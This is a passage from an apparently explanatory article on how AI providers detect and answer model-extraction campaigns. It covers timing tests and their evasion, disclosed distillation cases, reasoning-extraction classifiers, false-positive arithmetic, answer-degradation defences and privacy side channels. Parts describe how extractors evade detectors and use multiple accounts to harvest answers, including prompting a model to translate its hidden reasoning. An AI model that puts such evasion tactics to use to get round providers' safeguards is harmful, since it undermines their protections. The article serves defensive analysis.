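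An active test has the same limitation. The provider can delay the end of randomly chosen answers by a fraction of a second and check whether requests on other accounts then start later too. Because the provider chose the delays at random, it can calculate exactly how likely the result would be if the accounts were unrelated. In Khilar's live tests, this method linked separate halves of several campaigns, but it also showed that the legitimate company's accounts shared workers. In Khilar's earlier study, a simulated test slowed some accounts and checked whether their work moved to others. It flagged a legitimate team with backup accounts in 82% to 98% of runs.

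Extractors can avoid leaving timing evidence, and some ways of organising the work produce exactly the same records as independent customers would. In those cases, no timing test can detect the campaign at a rate higher than its false-alarm rate. How much evasion slows the extractor depends on the provider's limits. In simulations on the real platform traffic, an extractor who knew every detector could escape with almost no loss of speed when the limits were loose. When each account could send only three requests a minute and the extractor could run few requests at once, the best evasion kept 55% to 61% of the normal speed.

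Once timing has linked the accounts, a provider could merge their queries and run a sequence detector on the combined history. Neither of Khilar's studies tried this. Merging would restore the order that splitting had hidden, but eight workers running at once would interleave eight sequences of queries. The detector would have to separate them first or learn to recognise extraction in the mixture.

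## How would such a detector be run on a live service?

A provider running a detector has to decide how often to check each account, how much evidence to require and what to do about the accounts it flags. In 2026, AI companies and US agencies published some of their answers to these questions, mostly in outline.

### What companies disclosed in 2026

In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of extracting abilities from its Claude models through more than 16 million exchanges on about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of roughly 670 exchanges per account. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these exchanges and DeepSeek for about 150,000. Google reported a single campaign of over 100,000 requests against its Gemini models, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*.

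If an account sends only extraction queries, 670 seem like enough, since 31 were enough in the two-topic example. But one reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed extraction queries with requests from unrelated customers. Anthropic traced the campaigns largely through evidence outside the text of the queries, such as IP addresses, shared payment methods and coordinated timing.

In October, Anthropic published a second disclosure, *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), about the reasoning that Claude writes out before answering. Xu Chao reports in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) that Anthropic tested how much this reasoning helps an extractor. A surrogate trained on one Claude model's full reasoning scored 80.4% on a programming benchmark, while one trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%.

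Anthropic's first measure restricts access without detecting anyone. API accounts created after August 31, 2026 can't edit earlier context in conversations with certain models, which blocks one way of extracting hidden reasoning. The second measure is a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract reasoning, for example by asking Claude to translate it into another language. Anthropic reports a false-positive rate below 0.1% for the classifier. Accounts that keep trying face tighter usage limits and possible bans. Anthropic has closed tens of thousands of accounts, often less than two hours after a campaign began, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026).

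Early evidence suggests that these measures cut the amount of data harvested by about 90% to 99%. This is Anthropic's own estimate of the reasoning extracted, and it can only include extraction that the company recognises. It also combines the effects of access restrictions, blocking and bans. Anthropic acknowledges that it has not yet faced a highly sophisticated and persistent attempt to get around the full set of defences, as Radar Digital notes.

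Neither Xu nor Radar Digital reports what share of extractors the classifier catches, what information its two stages use, or whether any part of the system is a sequence model. The known examples don't require a sequence model, because a request to translate hidden reasoning is suspicious by itself and per-query screening could catch it. By restricting access, Anthropic may have forced extractors to send more conspicuous queries. OpenAI described a similar campaign in September, in which the operators manipulated interactions with its models to reproduce protected reasoning. The restrictions help less against someone who wants only the final answers, which can be collected with ordinary-looking questions.

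### What the US agencies recommend

In their September advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI tell providers to look for anomalies in prompts, accounts, networks and behaviour. They recommend comparing each account's usage with its subscription and watching for new accounts that immediately use the maximum allowed or send requests at the rate of a large company. A provider can run these checks on an account's first day, before a sequence detector has many queries to analyse. But a business that moves an existing product to a new API account could trigger the same alarms.

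The agencies also want model companies, cloud platforms and resellers to compare what they see. Extractors spread their queries across providers and automatically switch routes when a provider blocks one, so no single company can reassemble the full sequence.

None of this advice depends on the order of the questions. A company could also use order as evidence, but it would first have to keep false alarms rare.

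### Most accounts are innocent

Suppose 50 of a service's 100,000 accounts belong to extractors, and a detector catches 90% of them. The share of flagged accounts that belong to extractors then depends largely on the false-positive rate.

| False-positive rate | Extractors flagged | Ordinary users flagged | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 45 | 1,000 | 4% |
| 0.3% | 45 | 300 | 13% |
| 0.1% | 45 | 100 | 31% |
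| 0.01% | 45 | 10 | 82% |

If π is the share of accounts that belong to extractors, TPR the true-positive rate and FPR the false-positive rate, then

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR).

Catching every extractor instead of 90% would hardly help. At a 1% false-positive rate, precision would rise only from 4.3% to 4.8%.

A second check can help much more if it uses different evidence. Suppose the provider examines payment and network records for the 1,045 accounts flagged at the 1% rate. If this check also catches 90% of extractors and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary users, about 40 extractors and 10 ordinary users remain. Precision rises to 80%, but the second check misses 10% of the extractors the first check caught.

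This calculation assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. A second model given the same queries would probably repeat many of the first one's errors. For example, any detector that relies on queries alone can mistake teams that evaluate models for extractors.

### Why repeated checks cause more false alarms

The table assumes one verdict per account, but a live service checks accounts repeatedly. If each check has a false-positive rate of α and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in k checks is

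1 − (1 − α)^k.

With α = 0.1% and one check a day, an ordinary user has a 31% chance of a false alarm within a year. On the service above, that would mean about 30,600 wrongly flagged accounts.

Repeated checks of the same growing history share most of their evidence, so the chance of a false alarm rises more slowly than it would if the checks were independent. One test in the earlier two-topic example flagged anyone with 20 or more topic switches in 50 steps and had a false-positive rate of 0.09%. If the provider applies that test to the latest 50 steps after every query, an ordinary user has about a 12% chance of a false alarm within 1,000 steps, according to a standard approximation for overlapping windows.

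Raising the threshold to 25 switches lowers that chance to about 0.05%, but it also lowers the share of extractors caught in their first 50 steps from 94% to 56%. The provider can still catch the rest in later windows.

A simpler method is to divide the acceptable false-positive rate by the planned number of checks. It works however the checks depend on one another, but it is stricter than necessary when they overlap. Here it would require 26 switches. The one-sided likelihood-ratio test described earlier needs no such correction, but its guarantee holds only if the provider knows how ordinary users behave.

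A provider can set the threshold for a neural network such as ATOM from recorded histories. It runs the detector over a month of queries from each of many ordinary accounts and records each account's highest suspicion score. If the provider sets the threshold so that only 0.1% of these highest scores exceed it, about 0.1% of similar accounts should have a false alarm in a month. The provider has to choose a period because an account open for years has many more chances to exceed the threshold.

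The same problem arises when a provider screens individual requests and penalizes customers who are blocked repeatedly. With a false-positive rate of 0.1% per request, a customer who sends 10,000 requests will have ten wrongly blocked on average. A rule that tightens a customer's limits after ten blocks would therefore mostly affect heavy users. Counting blocks as a share of requests would be fairer, although some honest customers would still exceed the threshold because their work resembles extraction.

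### How much history, and how soon?

A long history helps the provider detect extractors who mix in ordinary queries, but it takes more storage. Storing embeddings of the latest 1,500 queries, each with 384 numbers at four bytes per number, takes about 2.3 megabytes per account, or 230 gigabytes for 100,000 accounts. A recurrent network with a memory of 128 numbers needs about half a kilobyte per account.

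The smaller memory causes a problem when the provider retrains the network, because the new version can't use the numbers that the old one stored. The provider then has to replay the original queries, run both versions for a while, or start every account from zero. A human reviewer also needs the original queries to judge whether an alarm makes sense.

The provider must also decide how soon to act on a detector's output. If it bans each account after 100 extraction queries, someone who wants 16 million answers needs 160,000 accounts, nearly seven times as many as in the February campaigns. If it waits for 1,000 queries, they need only 16,000. Banning accounts early therefore helps when new ones are hard to obtain. Anthropic has tightened verification for educational, security research and startup accounts, which extractors had often exploited.

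A provider can gain time by limiting how fast new accounts may send queries. If a detector needs 100 queries to classify an account reliably, an account restricted to 100 queries on its first day can't send thousands before the detector has classified it. The limit would inconvenience some new customers, but it would apply to every new account, so the provider wouldn't be accusing anyone of extraction.

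#### When normal use changes

Ordinary users' behaviour changes with new features, school terms and the release of new models. Model releases are particularly difficult for a detector because extractors respond to them too. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Ordinary customers probably try a new model at the same time, so the provider's record of normal behaviour is least reliable when extractors are switching to it.

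The provider can compare new traffic with several earlier periods and temporarily let the detector trigger only a human review. Also reviewing a random sample of unflagged accounts would help the provider estimate how many extractors the detector is missing. The provider shouldn't add all recent traffic to the reference data, because some of it might be extraction queries.

### Choosing a response

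Different responses call for different amounts of evidence. Let b be the probability that an account belongs to an extractor, H the harm that a response prevents if it does, and C the harm to the user if it doesn't. The response is worthwhile when

b > C / (C + H).

Suppose that slowing an extractor down prevents 10 units of harm, while slowing an ordinary user down causes 1 unit. Slowing an account down makes sense once b exceeds 9%. If banning an extractor prevents 20 units but banning an ordinary user causes 80, banning makes sense only once b exceeds 80%. On the service above, a flag at the 0.1% false-positive rate gives an average probability of 31%, which is enough for slowing accounts down but not for banning them. A flag at the 1% rate is not enough for either without more evidence.

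Human review can supply that evidence, but reviewers' time is limited. At 20 minutes per account, the 145 accounts flagged at the 0.1% rate take about 48 hours to review, and the 1,045 flagged at the 1% rate take about 350 hours. A provider could slow the accounts down during the review and ban only those against which reviewers find independent evidence.

#### Altered answers

A provider can also keep answering but make the answers less useful for training. *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the agencies want companies to do this subtly, without telling the user, when a request is very likely malicious. An extractor who doesn't notice the change has no reason to open a new account. But NSA, CISA and FBI also report that extractors use sophisticated quality checks to detect such countermeasures.

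Secretly altering answers may harm a wrongly flagged customer more than a ban would. A banned customer knows to complain or use another service, but one who receives a subtly wrong answer may put it into a product or a medical document without realizing it. Altering answers therefore requires either particularly strong evidence of extraction or a change that makes the answers harder to learn from without making them less correct.

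Two earlier academic defences base the alteration on a user's earlier queries. *Bucks for Buckets* (Dubiński, Pawlak and colleagues, 2023) introduces B4B, which protects encoders, models that return embeddings. B4B divides the embedding space into regions, or "buckets", counts how many a user's queries have reached, and adds more noise to the returned embeddings as that count grows. A customer working on one task should stay within a small part of the space, while an extractor needs to cover much more of it.

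B4B also transforms the embeddings differently for each account. Extractors who pool embeddings from several accounts must first work out how the versions correspond, which makes colluding accounts less useful even if the provider never finds out which ones belong together.

QUEEN (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), a defence for classifiers, tracks the cumulative sensitivity of each user's queries. It estimates a query's sensitivity from its position relative to the centre of its class in the victim model's feature space. When the cumulative sensitivity is high, QUEEN alters the probabilities in the answers so that training on them updates the surrogate model in the wrong direction.

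Both defences depend mainly on which queries a user has sent, so they don't need a sequence detector. They also avoid a single yes-or-no decision at the start, since early answers can stay accurate while suspicion is low. But a measure that only grows will eventually count against a loyal customer with varied interests. A provider could give old queries less weight, though this would also help a patient extractor.

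### The cost to ordinary users

Since September 24, Anthropic has charged for certain requests that its safeguards block, provided the safeguard's false-positive rate is below 0.1%. This makes repeated extraction attempts more expensive, but as Radar Digital points out, ordinary users also pay when the classifier wrongly blocks their requests. Refunding users who appeal successfully would reduce this harm while keeping persistent extraction expensive.

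Providers also lose income when they turn extractors away. Xu reports that Anthropic says it has given up meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens of traffic (a token is a short piece of text). A company that relies on this income has a financial reason to detect less extraction than it could.

### Privacy of stored histories

A sequence detector needs a record of users' queries, which might contain business plans, medical questions or unpublished code. Replacing the text with embeddings doesn't make the record anonymous, because someone with the right model can sometimes reconstruct much of the text. The provider can reduce the risk by deleting old queries, restricting who may read them, and storing only the detector's saved state, not the queries, for accounts that have raised no suspicion. However, deleting queries sooner leaves less material for investigating a slow extraction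 campaign.

Sharing one log across all users also risks revealing one user's queries to another. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) examined defences that reject a query when it closely resembles an earlier one. If the log is shared, an attacker can submit a guess, and a rejection suggests that someone else has already asked nearly the same thing.

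For example, a journalist who suspects that a company is preparing a merger could submit possible versions of its press release. An unexpected refusal could be enough to confirm that someone had already sent a similar text, even if the model's answers revealed nothing.

Keeping a separate log for each account prevents this leak, but it also stops the detector from recognising a campaign spread over many accounts. As a compromise, the service could let only an account's own history affect its immediate responses, and compare accounts later in a restricted system. Investigators could then act on evidence from a group of accounts, so that a single matching query would not trigger a visible response. This would make the log harder to probe, but would give an extractor using many accounts more time to collect answers.
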